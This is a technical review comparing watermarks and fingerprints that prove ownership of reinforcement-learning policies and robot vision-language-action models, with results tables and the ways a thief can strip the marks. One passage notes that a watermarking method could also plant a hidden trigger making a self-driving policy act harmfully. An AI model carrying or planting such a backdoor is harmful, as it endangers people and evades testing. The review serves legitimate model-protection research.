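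To train the detector, the owner needs the marked model and two others for comparison. One is a clean model, fine-tuned on unaltered images, and the other is a "noise" model, fine-tuned on images with random other messages. The noise model is there so that the detector learns to recognise the owner's message and not hidden messages in general. Part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tri}} = \max\big(0,\; d(v_c, v_r) - d(v_c, v_w) + 0.5\big)$$

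where v_c, v_r and v_w are the new projector's outputs for the clean, noise and marked models, and d is the distance between two outputs. The loss reaches zero when the marked model is farther from the clean model than the noise model is, by at least 0.5.

The verifier first checks that the suspect model can still do its tasks. It then swaps in the two parts and runs each task 50 times, recording ten probabilities per run. Their average is the detector's confidence that the model is marked. Sun and colleagues call the mark a backdoor, but the inserted parts act as its trigger, not a secret image shown to the model during the test.

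They tested the method in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The success rates here are averages over four sets of tasks:

| Model | Success, clean | Success, marked | Confidence, marked | Highest confidence, clean or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.1% | 99.7% or more | 0.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 95.2% | 96.0% | 99.9% or more | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% |

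The mark had no consistent effect on performance. The largest drop in success rate was on one set of OpenVLA-OFT tasks, from 99.6% to 96.8%, but the unmarked model in that comparison was an official release. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues report 96.2% for a clean model on the same tasks, so much of the drop may come from differences between training runs.

The detector separates marked and unmarked models almost perfectly, but Sun and colleagues tested it on only a few unmarked models. Their formula for limiting false claims treats thousands of probabilities from the same model as separate trials, which they aren't. This matters because, in their own experiments, a simpler detector without the new projector gave an officially released unmarked model a 98% confidence that it was marked. The final detector corrected this error, but only tests on many more unmarked models could show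 how often it makes similar ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried fingerprinting on the same kind of model, with poor results. Their fingerprint gave the marked model a similarity of 1.0000 to itself, while a fine-tuned copy scored 0.9989 against it and a clean model scored 0.9979. In a second test, adversarial examples fooled the clean model 76% of the time and the marked model 52% of the time. This doesn't show that a method like FLARE would fail, because they had adapted the adversarial examples from an attack and hadn't selected them to leave other models unaffected.

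The comparison does point to a difficulty for fingerprints, though, because the clean and marked models were fine-tuned from the same public base model on the same tasks, which makes them much more alike than two policies trained separately. Many honest competitors of a robotics company will also have models that share its base model and tasks. A trained-in mark can tell such models apart because the owner adds it after they diverge.

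This method requires much greater access to the suspect model, because the verifier has to insert parts into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that black-box access isn't enough, but they argue that an operator could provide the necessary connections without handing over all the weights. The operator would still have to cooperate, and the owner's projector has to fit the suspect's vision network.

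None of the three tests works if the verifier can only watch the robot. Amir and colleagues describe the 2019 and 2021 designs as requiring white-box access, though both need only the agent's actions and control over the states it encounters.

### What the owner pays

The two earlier designs don't need FLARE's five independent policies to make the mark, although the owner still needs unmarked policies to measure the test's false alarm rate. GuardVLA loses much of this advantage because it requires training two comparison models. Sun and colleagues report about 227 GPU-hours for the marked model, 228 for each comparison model, and only 0.12 for the detector. An owner who was going to fine-tune the model anyway would need about 457 extra GPU-hours.

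The risk to the agent's behaviour depends on where the mark is. Behzadan and Hsu avoid most of it by using impossible states, while Chen and colleagues accept some odd actions in real ones. Customers bear a different risk, because they have to trust that the owner hasn't hidden anything worse. Behzadan and Hsu point out that the same method could teach a self-driving policy to do something harmful when it meets a particular sequence of states, and that ordinary testing with random inputs might not reveal this. (They also suggest a benign use, a hidden sequence that makes an agent stop safely.)

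Watermarking takes even more training if the owner wants to know which customer leaked a policy. Chen and Gündüz (2026) point out in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* that most existing policy watermarks can show only that a mark is present. To trace a leak, the owner would have to train each customer's copy with a different mark, which Liu and colleagues describe as a separate trigger behaviour.

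An owner using Chen and colleagues' design could mark each copy differently by reusing the same damage-free states and varying the unusual actions. With four possible actions, each state has three alternatives to the usual one, so six states allow 3⁶ = 729 different marks. But the owner would still have to fine-tune each copy and check that it performs well. Marking copies for 20 customers with GuardVLA would take about 4,540 GPU-hours and require a detector with 427 million parameters for each copy. GuardVLA's six-bit messages allow only 64 different marks, and Sun and colleagues tested one of them.

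Each added mark also raises the chance of a false match. If an unmarked policy has a 4.2% chance of matching any one mark, as in the better CartPole result, and the errors are independent, it has a 58% chance of matching at least one of 20. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the owner would need a false-match rate of about 0.26% per mark.

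## Watermarks added when the policy chooses its actions

A run-time watermark changes only the random numbers that the policy uses to choose actions, so the owner can mark copies for 20 customers with 20 secret keys and no training. The owner has to add the watermark before release, and the test works only if the suspect agent still gets its random numbers from the marked sampler.

### Shaping a robot's noise

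Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), by Amir and colleagues, is for policies that add random noise to an average action. It replaces the usual noise ε with keyed noise W, so that the action at step k is

$$a_k = \mu(o_k) + \Sigma(o_k)\,W_k$$

As before, μ is the average action for the observation o, and Σ sets how widely the agent's actions vary around it. The key is a random seed and a frequency band, for example 0.5 to 5 Hz. The owner generates random noise from the seed, filters it to keep mainly the frequencies in the band, and rescales it to a variance of 1. The robot then trembles slightly in a pattern that only somebody with the key can reproduce.

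A simple filter, for example, adds each random number to the one before it and divides the sum by √2. The numbers 0.6, −0.2 and 1.4 then give (0.6 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.28 and (−0.2 + 1.4)/√2 = 0.85. Each output still follows the standard normal distribution, because the sum of two independent normal variables is normal and dividing it by √2 gives a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But neighbouring outputs share an input, so their correlation is 0.5 instead of zero. The mark therefore can't be detected from a single noise value, only from how successive values are related. Amir and colleagues prove that the same holds for any stable filter of this type.

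The paper concludes that the policy's actions for a given observation also keep their distribution. This doesn't strictly follow, because a robot's observations depend on its earlier noise, which is now related to its current noise. This relationship can also affect performance. For a simulated pendulum, a band of 1.2 to 2.49 Hz interfered with the policy, while a band of 0.1 to 1.5 Hz did not.

### Why the robot's physics cancels out

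The verifier sees how the robot moves, not the commands that the policy sends. Inertia and friction change the signal on the way, and the verifier usually doesn't know by how much. Amir and colleagues get around this with coherency, which works like a correlation coefficient for each frequency f:

$$C(f) = \frac{P_{WM}(f)}{\sqrt{P_W(f)\,P_M(f)}}$$

W is the keyed noise and M is the observed motion. P_W and P_M are their power at that frequency, and P_WM measures how consistently W and M vary together.

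Suppose that the robot responds linearly and in the same way throughout the recording. At each frequency, its physics then multiplies the signal by a fixed factor H(f) and shifts it by a fixed delay. If the keyed noise were the only thing moving the robot, the result would be

$$|C| = \frac{|H|\,P_W}{\sqrt{P_W\cdot |H|^2 P_W}} = 1$$

The factor by which the robot scales the trembling cancels out of the coherency unless it is zero, so a heavy robot that passes on a tenth of the trembling gives the same coherency as a light one that passes on nearly all of it. The verifier can even compare noise in the motor torques with speeds estimated from video.

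In practice the robot also makes purposeful movements, and the measurements contain errors. Their effect depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the power of the mark in the recording divided by the power of everything else at the same frequency:

$$|C|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{SINR}}{\mathrm{SINR}+1}$$

If the mark is as strong as everything else combined, the SINR is 1, the squared coherency is 1/2 and the coherency is 0.71. Doubling the size of the noise quadruples its power, which raises the SINR to 4, the squared coherency to 4/5 and the coherency to 0.89. But turning up the noise would also make the policy more erratic. A policy that strays little from its average action carries a faint mark. The owner can raise the SINR without adding noise by choosing a band in which the robot makes few purposeful movements.

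A wrong key still gives a coherency above zero. The verifier estimates coherency by cutting the recording into segments and averaging over them. With n independent segments, unrelated signals have a squared coherency of about 1/n by chance. Amir and colleagues typically had 5,000 measurements and recommend segments of 64 for that length, which gives about 78 segments and a chance level of about 0.013. Longer recordings lower the chance level, so the verifier can detect a fainter mark.

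A real robot's dynamics vary, and they change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. A sudden change in Σ also spreads some of the mark outside its band. Both effects lower the coherency, so they are more likely to make the test miss a copy than wrongly flag an independent policy.

The verifier also doesn't know exactly how often the policy acts or when it started. The full test therefore has four steps:

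1. Generate the keyed noise again from the seed.
2. Stretch or compress it to fit each plausible rate of action.
3. Slide it along the recording to find the best starting point.
4. Average the coherency over the band and over all the movements tracked, and keep the highest score.

Without the third step, detection quickly got worse when the recording started late. With it, detection stayed nearly perfect even for long delays.

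### Detection from motion capture and video

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a real wheeled robot and several simulated ones, always on policies they had trained with PPO:

| Task | Remote observation | Length of one recording |
|---|---|---|
| Real wheeled robot driving to random goals | Motion capture | 50 s |
| Simulated robot driving to random goals | Video | 50 s |
| Simulated pendulum on a cart | Video | 25 s |
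| Simulated two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | Video from the side | 50 s |

Each recording covers about 1,000 actions, after which detection stopped improving in most tasks. CoNoCo separated marked from unmarked runs almost perfectly in the simulated tasks and was among the best methods on the real robot. Rewards stayed about the same. Of the three alternatives tested, only a mark made of several sine waves was as easy to detect. But a verifier could also detect that mark with the wrong key, so it can't be used to show who owns a policy.

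The unmarked runs used the same policy as the marked ones, so the test was detecting the mark rather than differences in skill or driving style. The results are weaker evidence of how CoNoCo would perform on a new robot, because Amir and colleagues had tuned its settings by hand on these tasks to improve detection. The real robot data also included only 40 unmarked recordings. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

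Amir and colleagues tested detection from video only on computer-generated images of simulated robots. For the real robot, they used motion capture. An ordinary security camera would add blur, shadows and compression. CoNoCo still worked when they altered their existing data to imitate some practical problems, including 200 missing measurements. Changing the viewing angle mattered only beyond 60 degrees in both directions. But every camera was stationary and always had a clear view. People, machinery or the robot's own body would interrupt the tracking if they blocked that view, a problem Amir and colleagues leave to future work.

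They also left deterministic policies for later. Chang and colleagues, a group that includes all three of the original researchers, have since measured what the added noise costs a deterministic controller:

| Simulated task | Measure | Deterministic | Ordinary noise | Marked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal | Final distance from goal | 0.240 m | 0.242 m | 0.240 m |
| Landing a spacecraft | Average return | 265.8 | 254.8 | 253.8 |
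| Three-a-side football | Scoring rate | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The difference in the landing task is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 85 to 102. In football, adding noise lowers performance whether or not the noise carries the mark. The owner of a deterministic policy therefore loses one advantage of run-time marking, because the marked policy no longer acts exactly like the original.

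### The dispute over filtering

CoNoCo puts its signal into one frequency band, and Liu and colleagues argue that somebody could find this band and filter it out with little effort. They tested this on robot actions marked with sine waves at 1 to 2 Hz, not with CoNoCo itself. Filtering reduced the share of marked runs they detected from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18% for another, while changing the actions only modestly. Sine waves show up as sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum, so they are probably easier to find than CoNoCo's noise, which is spread across a whole band.

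Amir and colleagues had already considered filtering and concluded that it would ruin the policy, but they based this on a calculation with an artificial signal rather than a test on a robot. They assumed that 60% of the policy's own signal lay inside the secret band, so removing the mark also removed much of the intended behaviour and distorted the actions by 37.5%. The damage would be smaller with less overlap, and they advise choosing a band that the policy hardly uses. This makes the mark easier to detect, but it also means that filtering can remove it with less harm to the policy.

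Chang and colleagues' later experiment mostly supports the criticism. They filtered the actions of a simulated robot that drove to a goal while sending one of eight messages through its noise. The share of messages they read correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%, where guessing would give 12.5%, and the robot's average distance from its goal rose by only 4.3%. They now describe filtering as the more practical attack on their method. They assumed that the attacker already knew the band, and nobody seems to have shown how easily an outsider could find CoNoCo's band. They accept that someone with recordings of the same robot unmarked could notice the extra power.

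The effect of adding noise to hide the mark varies widely by task. Amir and colleagues could still detect the mark in the simulated runner when the added noise was stronger than the policy's own actions. In Chang and colleagues' driving task, noise five times as strong as the mark reduced the share of correct messages to 16.5% and moved the robot only 0.5% farther from its goal on average. In their landing task, noise slightly weaker than the mark left every message readable but cut successful landings from 79% to 7%. The mark seems safest on robots that do precise work, since they can't work well with much added noise.

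### Keyed seeds for larger robot models

Liu and colleagues' alternative is to place the key earlier in the process. A vision-language-action model starts with a long list of random numbers, called the latent seed, and uses it with the images and instruction to produce a short sequence of movements, or chunk. A world-action model uses the seed to predict how the scene will change and then works out the actions that would bring this about. In both cases, the owner can replace the ordinary seed z with

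$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;z + \beta\,r$$

where r is a list of random numbers generated from the key, the identifier of the run and the number of the chunk. The strength β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.6, the formula gives 0.8z + 0.6r. Since z and r are independent standard normal variables, the result is also normal, with variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. It has the same distribution as an ordinary seed, but its correlation with r is 0.6. The model then mixes the seed into the whole movement, so there is no fixed band to filter.

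Liu and colleagues set β to 1 in their main experiments, so a marked seed consisted entirely of keyed numbers. They marked at most five chunks in each run, at positions that also depended on the key. Their argument requires the numbers in r to be independent of each other, but their description of the experiments mentions "four Gaussian tones in the 1–2 Hz band", and it is unclear how the two fit together. If these tones made up the whole seed, its numbers would not be independent, and it would no longer look like ordinary noise.

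#### Working back to the seed

The verifier doesn't see the seed, only the commands that reach the motors, and has to find a seed that would explain them:

1. Start with a random guess.
2. Run the owner's model with this guess and the images and instruction that the suspect model received.
3. Compare the predicted commands with the recorded ones, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat from several starting points and keep the best result.

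The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \text{predicted commands} - \text{recorded commands}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where σ and λ set the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises implausibly large seeds. This matters because the motors receive only some of the model's outputs, and many different seeds could produce the same ones.

One could instead run the model's calculation backwards from the actions. This reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.97 when Liu and colleagues filled in the missing outputs correctly, but it was no better than guessing when they left them unspecified. Their search reached an AUC of 0.78 without knowing the missing outputs.

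The verifier then scores how well the recovered seeds match the numbers generated from the owner's key, and measures how far this score exceeds the scores of 32 decoy keys. The verifier adds up the results from several runs to get the final score. Repeating the calculation requires the owner's model, the suspect's camera images and instructions, and the identifier of each run, so a video of the robot is not enough.

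#### Results with 16 runs

Liu and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 (vision-language-action) and LingBot-VA (world-action), on simulated tasks for one robot arm (LIBERO-10) and for two (RoboTwin). The true positive rate is the share of marked cases detected, here with a threshold that 1% of wrong keys would pass:

| Model and tasks | Task success, unmarked | Task success, marked | AUC, one run | True positive rate, 16 runs |
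|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94% | 96% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57% | 53% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| π0.5, one arm | 96% | 96% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| π0.5, two arms | 50% | 57% | 0.85 | 1.00 |

With 16 runs, the test detected the mark every time in all four combinations. However, each detection rate comes from repeatedly drawing groups of 16 from one collection of runs, so it measures how reliably the test can detect one marked service, not how it would perform on many different suspects.

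Liu and colleagues imitated a reseller who alters the commands before they reach the robot. They tried clipping large commands, smoothing the commands, adding jitter and adding delays. LingBot-VA's mark remained detectable after every change. Detection was weakest for π0.5 with one arm, where the true positive rate averaged 0.84 over the standard settings. Under heavy smoothing or heavy jitter, the rate stayed below 0.2 even with 64 runs, although the robot still succeeded about 95% of the time. For this model and these tasks, a reseller could therefore hide the mark without making the robot noticeably worse.

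Collecting more runs helps a lot if each contains at least some evidence. Let d be the difference between the average scores of marked and unmarked runs, measured in standard deviations. With n runs and a false positive rate of 1%, Liu and colleagues' formula for the true positive rate is

$$\Phi\big(d\sqrt{n} - 2.33\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One can calculate d from the AUC for a single run and compare the predictions with the reported rates for π0.5 with one arm:

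| Commands | d | 16 runs, predicted | 16 runs, reported | 64 runs, predicted | 64 runs, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard smoothing | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heavy smoothing | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

By the same formula, detecting the mark 95% of the time under heavy smoothing would take roughly 600 to 1,000 runs. That many may be possible in a simulator, but they would be hard to collect from a working robot.

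Delays are easier to handle. With 16 runs, a one-step delay reduced the true positive rate to 0.28, but the rate returned to 1.00 once the verifier shifted the recording to compensate.

The mark also survives some changes to the weights, as long as the model still uses the keyed sampler. Liu and colleagues detected every fine-tuned version with 16 runs. The worst detection result was 0.56, for a pruned version of π0.5 controlling two arms, and it rose to 1.00 with 64 runs. They also tested an attacker who had the weights and the verifier and fine-tuned a model specifically to hide the mark. No combination tested defeated detection while leaving the robot useful. But a new model trained to imitate the marked one doesn't inherit the mark.

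### Telling licensees apart

If each customer's copy has its own key, the owner can find out who leaked a policy by testing a recording with every key. Liu and colleagues tried this with the true key and 32 decoys. From a single run, they always picked the right key for LingBot-VA, but for π0.5 they did so only 44% of the time with one arm and 23% with two. With 16 runs, they always picked the right key.

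A suspect policy may also carry none of the keys, but one key will still score highest. Liu and colleagues therefore name a customer only if the highest score exceeds a limit they set using unmarked runs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they named the right key in at least 99% of cases with 16 runs. The limit applies to the highest of all 33 scores, so it already accounts for the greater risk of a false match when testing many keys.

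Chang and colleagues instead send a customer or operator number as a series of symbols. Each symbol has its own noise pattern, and the verifier checks which pattern best fits each part of the recording. In the simulated landing task, they sent 10 bits, enough for 1,024 customers, in 11.5 seconds and read the whole message correctly 90% of the time. On real hardware, four wheeled robots each sent a 2-bit symbol, and the researchers used motion capture to recover all four symbols after 10 seconds in each of 20 trials. With wrong keys, the results were close to chance. The verifier should make the recording in person, because somebody could present old footage of a licensed robot, which would still contain a valid number, as footage of the suspect.

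Both designs are for robots with continuous actions. Chen and Gündüz offer a version for policies that choose from a short list, such as those that play Atari games. Suppose a policy moves left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the owner has two customers, A and B. The owner places A at 0.25 and B at 0.75 on a circle with circumference 1. At each step, the key supplies a random number u, which moves both points around the circle. A copy goes left if its point lands between 0 and 0.7, and right otherwise:

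| u | A's point | A's copy | B's point | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | left | 0.85 | right |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | left | 0.05 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | right | 0.35 | left |

Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each copy still goes right 30% of the time. But the two copies act differently in 60% of steps, and the verifier, who knows u, can work out what each copy would have done.

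The verifier doesn't need to see the actions, only the states that follow. If a command to go right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise sends the agent left, seeing the agent go right in the last row raises the probability that the copy is A's from 0.5 to 0.8. The owner's program makes the same calculation and moves the points before the next step, so that the next action helps distinguish between the customers who are still plausible. In three small simulated tasks, the verifier read almost every ID correctly after about 40 to 50 steps. For 10-bit IDs, accuracy was 99% after 50 steps, compared with about 25% after 100 steps when the points didn't move.

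The method needs a policy with some randomness. The verifier also has to know the full state at every step and have a reasonable model of how actions change it. This is feasible in Chen and Gündüz's tasks, which have between 64 and 1,000 possible states, but much harder for a game observed as pixels.

Their experiments also measured only how well they could read IDs from marked policies. The procedure always returns the most likely ID, even for an unmarked policy, so an owner with two customers and only two possible IDs would always accuse one of them. Longer IDs would largely solve this problem, and Chen and Gündüz also sent 32-bit IDs, eight bits at a time. If an owner gave 20 customers random 32-bit IDs, and an unmarked policy produced an effectively random one, the chance that it matched a customer's ID would be about 1 in 215 million.

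## Whether the evidence survives changes to the copy

A thief who has the weights can discard a run-time watermark by supplying fresh random numbers. Fingerprints and trained-in watermarks are harder to discard because they depend on the weights, so the thief has to change the policy without spoiling it. The evidence also has to survive changes that aren't meant to hide anything, such as training the policy further for a new version of the task or compressing it to fit a cheaper computer.

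### Fine-tuning and pruning a fingerprinted policy

Tekgul and Asokan copied their six source policies and trained each copy for up to 200 more episodes. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a hundredth of its original value so that the copies would go on playing well. Then they ran the usual test with ten masks. Impact here means the return that the copy lost through the extra training, on the same scale as before:

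| Copy | Agreement, 50 episodes | Agreement, 100 episodes | Agreement, 200 episodes | Votes for "copy", 200 episodes | Impact, 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.00 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.87 |
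| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.51 |

The Pong copies lost no performance, and the test identified all of them easily. In Ms. Pac-Man, only the A2C copy kept its performance, and the votes against it fell from nine to eight to six as training went on, with six the minimum needed to identify it as a copy. Two hundred episodes of Ms. Pac-Man are only about 180,000 decisions, whereas Atari agents usually train on millions, so a thief could easily train the copy for longer. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of votes would have levelled off or kept falling.

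Tekgul and Asokan also pruned the copies, deleting the smallest weights in the network and then training the rest for 200 episodes to recover. This table gives the votes for "copy" out of ten, with the impact in brackets:

| Copy | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 10 (0.00) | 9 (0.00) | 6 (0.00) | 3 (1.00) |
| Pong, DQN | 10 (0.00) | 7 (0.80) | 1 (1.00) | 3 (1.00) |
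| Pong, PPO | 7 (0.00) | 7 (0.00) | 6 (1.00) | 7 (1.00) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 6 (0.39) | 7 (0.03) | 8 (0.30) | 6 (0.73) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 4 (0.79) | 0 (0.74) | 6 (0.86) | 4 (0.71) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.57) | 4 (0.62) | 1 (0.66) |

Some of the votes against badly damaged copies may be coincidental. The Ms. Pac-Man DQN copy got no votes with half its weights deleted but six with three quarters deleted, and it is hard to see why more damage would restore a fingerprint. A ruined policy may repeat one action, and if the masks push the source policy towards the same action, the two will agree.

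The two tables cover 42 altered copies. The test identified all 21 copies with an impact below 0.4. Of the 21 with an impact of at least 0.4, the test missed 16, and the other five got six or more votes despite playing badly.

### Whether a careful thief could have kept both

Tekgul and Asokan don't count an escape against the test if the copy has an impact of at least 0.4, a limit that they set and call generous. In Pong, a copy at the limit would lose 17 of a possible 42 points, so it would still win by about 4. In Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C copy would drop from 3,316 points to about 1,990 (again assuming that the worst possible score is close to zero), which is within the range of the independent A2C policies' averages. The limit is sensible for that agent, because a thief who could train a policy that good would have no reason to steal one and make it worse.

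The exact limit makes no difference in Pong, because every copy lost either nothing or at least 0.8. It matters more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the PPO copy got no votes after 100 episodes of fine-tuning and its impact was 0.40, exactly on the limit. The standard deviation over ten episodes was 0.26, so the true average could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

A bigger problem is that the rule excuses every failure on the DQN and PPO agents in Ms. Pac-Man. None of the fine-tuned or pruned copies of those agents played well, so these experiments can't show whether the test would have identified a copy that did. The fine-tuning may have caused the poor play. More training on the same task doesn't normally ruin an agent, yet the DQN copy had an impact of 0.79 after only 50 episodes at a very low learning rate. As the PPO copy went from 50 to 100 episodes, its play improved (the impact fell from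 0.85 to 0.40) while its votes fell from four to none. A thief could try many settings, save the copy at many points and keep the best version.

A more careful fine-tuner could therefore plausibly have produced a PPO copy that played well and passed as independent. The DQN agent provides some evidence against this, because a different kind of further training, described below, produced a copy that played better than the source and still got six votes.

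### Changing the actions instead of the weights

A copy can also, without any change to its weights, sometimes take a different action from the one its network ranks highest. If an exact copy does this in a share q of its decisions, its agreement with the source falls from 1 to 1 − q, so it has to do this in more than half of its decisions to get below the threshold of 0.5. Tekgul and Asokan found that copies which did this at random avoided identification only when their return also fell.

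Tekgul and Asokan also tried a detector called Visual Foresight, which predicts the agent's next observation and action from the recent ones. If the policy's chosen action is very different from the predicted one, the detector flags the observation as tampered with, and the agent takes the predicted action instead. This didn't harm normal play, but agreement with the source stayed high. They think this is because the recent observations also contain the mask once it has been on for a few steps, so the detector often predicts the same wrong action. When the copy instead responded to a flagged observation with a deliberately poor action, agreement fell further, but not enough to change the verdict.

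They tested these tricks separately from fine-tuning. A copy whose agreement started at only 0.62 would fall below the threshold after a much smaller drop.

### Fine-tuning and compressing a watermarked policy

Chen and colleagues put their marked policies through two changes. They fine-tuned them for 50 episodes in CartPole and 100 in LunarLander, where 100 episodes are about a tenth of the training needed for a new policy. For compression, they rounded the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The table gives the share of marked policies that the test still detected:

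| Marked policies | No change | Further fine-tuning | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, marked from the start | 96.7% | 95% | 91.5% |
| CartPole, marked by fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 89.2% |
| LunarLander, marked from the start | 100% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| LunarLander, marked by fine-tuning | 100% | 93.3% | 95.8% |

In both tasks, the mark was less durable when the owner added it to a finished policy, which is the method that takes less work. In CartPole, adding it this way raised the share of copies that escaped detection after fine-tuning from 5% to 17%. The size of the gap is uncertain because Chen and colleagues had only 20 marked policies for each task. If 17 of 20 policies pass a test, the true pass rate could be from about 62% to 97%.

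The choice of watermark states probably helps the watermark last. A thief's training doesn't include the owner's bonus for unusual actions, so it will undo any that lower the agent's score. In damage-free states, these actions barely affect the score, so the training does little to reverse them directly. But it doesn't reinforce them either, and updates made for other states can change them by accident.

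The compression results in CartPole are odd because detection fell by more than five percentage points, even though rounding to 16 bits usually changes a weight by at most 0.05% and should barely affect the action probabilities. Many marked policies may already have been close to the limit for detection, or the result may vary from one test to the next.

In LunarLander, the suspect has to match every recorded action, so a change with a 1% chance of altering each of six actions would let the copy escape detection about 6% of the time. FLARE tolerates much more change, because it still identifies a copy that differs from its source in half of the actions under six of the ten masks and in all of them under the other four.

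Chen and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at 50 episodes in CartPole because longer training made the policies play worse. They kept the original learning rate, however, so a thief who lowered it might train for longer without this damage. They also left out pruning, arguing that it would reduce performance too much. Tekgul and Asokan's Pong results suggest otherwise, since removing a quarter of the weights didn't lower the score of any of their three copies, and the A2C copy kept its score with three quarters removed. Chen and colleagues also point out that Behzadan and Hsu never tested their earlier watermark against changes to the policy.

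### A mark that outlasted every change tested

Sun and colleagues report much stronger results for GuardVLA, their watermark for robot models. They fine-tuned a marked model on a different set of tasks until it succeeded about 99% of the time, and the detector's confidence that the model was marked stayed close to 100%. The confidence also stayed close to 100% when they retrained a model to use one camera view instead of two, although the success rate reached only 85% to 87%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which is much harsher compression than Chen and colleagues used, reduced the success rate from 96.8% to 86.4%, but the confidence remained at 100%.

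They also trained a copy against the owner's own detector, which a real thief is unlikely to have. The confidence was still 100%, and the success rate fell to 86.6%. This training gave far more weight to doing the task than to hiding the mark, so the result doesn't rule out that a more determined attempt would succeed.

The difference probably arises partly because a GuardVLA verifier reads the model's internal features, while FLARE and Chen and colleagues' test use only the agent's actions.

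Sun and colleagues also give a condition under which a mark is certain to survive fine-tuning. Each update moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. If no gradient is larger than G, and the learning rates of all the updates add up to S, the weights can't move farther than GS. If the detector's score changes by at most L for each unit of movement, and Δ is the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked models, the mark survives as long as

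$$L\,G\,S < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

They don't measure L or G, so an owner can't use this to predict how much fine-tuning a mark will withstand, but it still helps compare experiments. Tekgul and Asokan's 200 episodes at a hundredth of the learning rate give the same S as 2 episodes at the full rate, if each episode has the same number of updates. By this measure, their fine-tuning was very gentle, which makes the collapse of the Ms. Pac-Man DQN copy even more surprising.

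### Why the figures don't show which method is more robust

It is tempting to set FLARE's 0.88 to 0.94 for fine-tuned Pong copies beside Chen and colleagues' 83% to 96.7%, but the figures measure different things:

| | Tekgul and Asokan (fingerprint) | Chen and colleagues (watermark) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pong, Ms. Pac-Man | CartPole, LunarLander |
| Fine-tuning | 200 episodes at a hundredth of the learning rate | 50 or 100 episodes at the original learning rate |
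| Compression | Deleting 25% to 90% of the weights, then fine-tuning | Rounding weights to 16 bits |
| What the figure means | Share of actions on which one copy matches its source | Share of marked policies that the test detects |
| False alarms on unaltered policies | None found | 1.6% to 5.8% |

Counted in Chen and colleagues' way, FLARE identified four of the six copies after 200 episodes, including all four that still played acceptably. An agreement of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that the test detects 94% of copies. Four out of four is a higher rate than 83%, but with so few copies, the true detection rate could be as low as 47% (at 95% confidence).

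The comparison would be unfair even with the same measure, because the games differ so much. CartPole has two actions and four numbers to observe, while Ms. Pac-Man has several moving enemies on a screen of thousands of pixels. FLARE did far better in Pong than in Ms. Pac-Man. The false alarm rates also matter, because a test that flags more policies that aren't copies can more easily catch altered copies.

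### Training for robustness to small input changes

FLARE depends on small changes to the input having a large effect on the policy, and a thief can use adversarial training to make a copy less sensitive to such changes. Developers also use this training for legitimate reasons, such as making an agent safer or more reliable, so a thief might defeat the fingerprint without intending to.

Suppose that g is the policy's preference for its best action over the next best, and that raising the brightness of input i by one unit changes g by $w_i$. If the effects simply add up, a mask that changes each input by at most ε can reduce the preference by at most

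$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An Atari policy typically reads four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. If each $w_i$ is only 0.001 in size, the sum is about 28, and a mask of FLARE's size, 0.05, can reduce the preference by 1.4, enough to change the action whenever g is below 1.4. Adversarial training reduces the sum or increases g. Once the largest possible reduction is smaller than g in almost every state, no mask of that size can change the action in more than a few states, however it was made.

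Tekgul and Asokan tested this with a published method called RADIAL-DQN, which adds a penalty for being easily misled to the normal training loss. They applied it to copies of their ordinary DQN agents. Then they used it to make robust source policies, took fingerprints from those, and put copies of them through the same training again. For each copy, they tested both the best version that came up during training and the final one:

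| Source policy | Best version: impact | Best version: agreement (votes) | Final version: impact | Final version: agreement (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.04 (0) | 0.00 | 0.04 (0) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary | −0.16 | 0.59 (6) | 0.39 | 0.29 (4) |
| Pong, already robust | 0.00 | 0.84 (8) | 0.00 | 0.89 (9) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, already robust | 0.15 | 0.61 (7) | 0.55 | 0.09 (1) |

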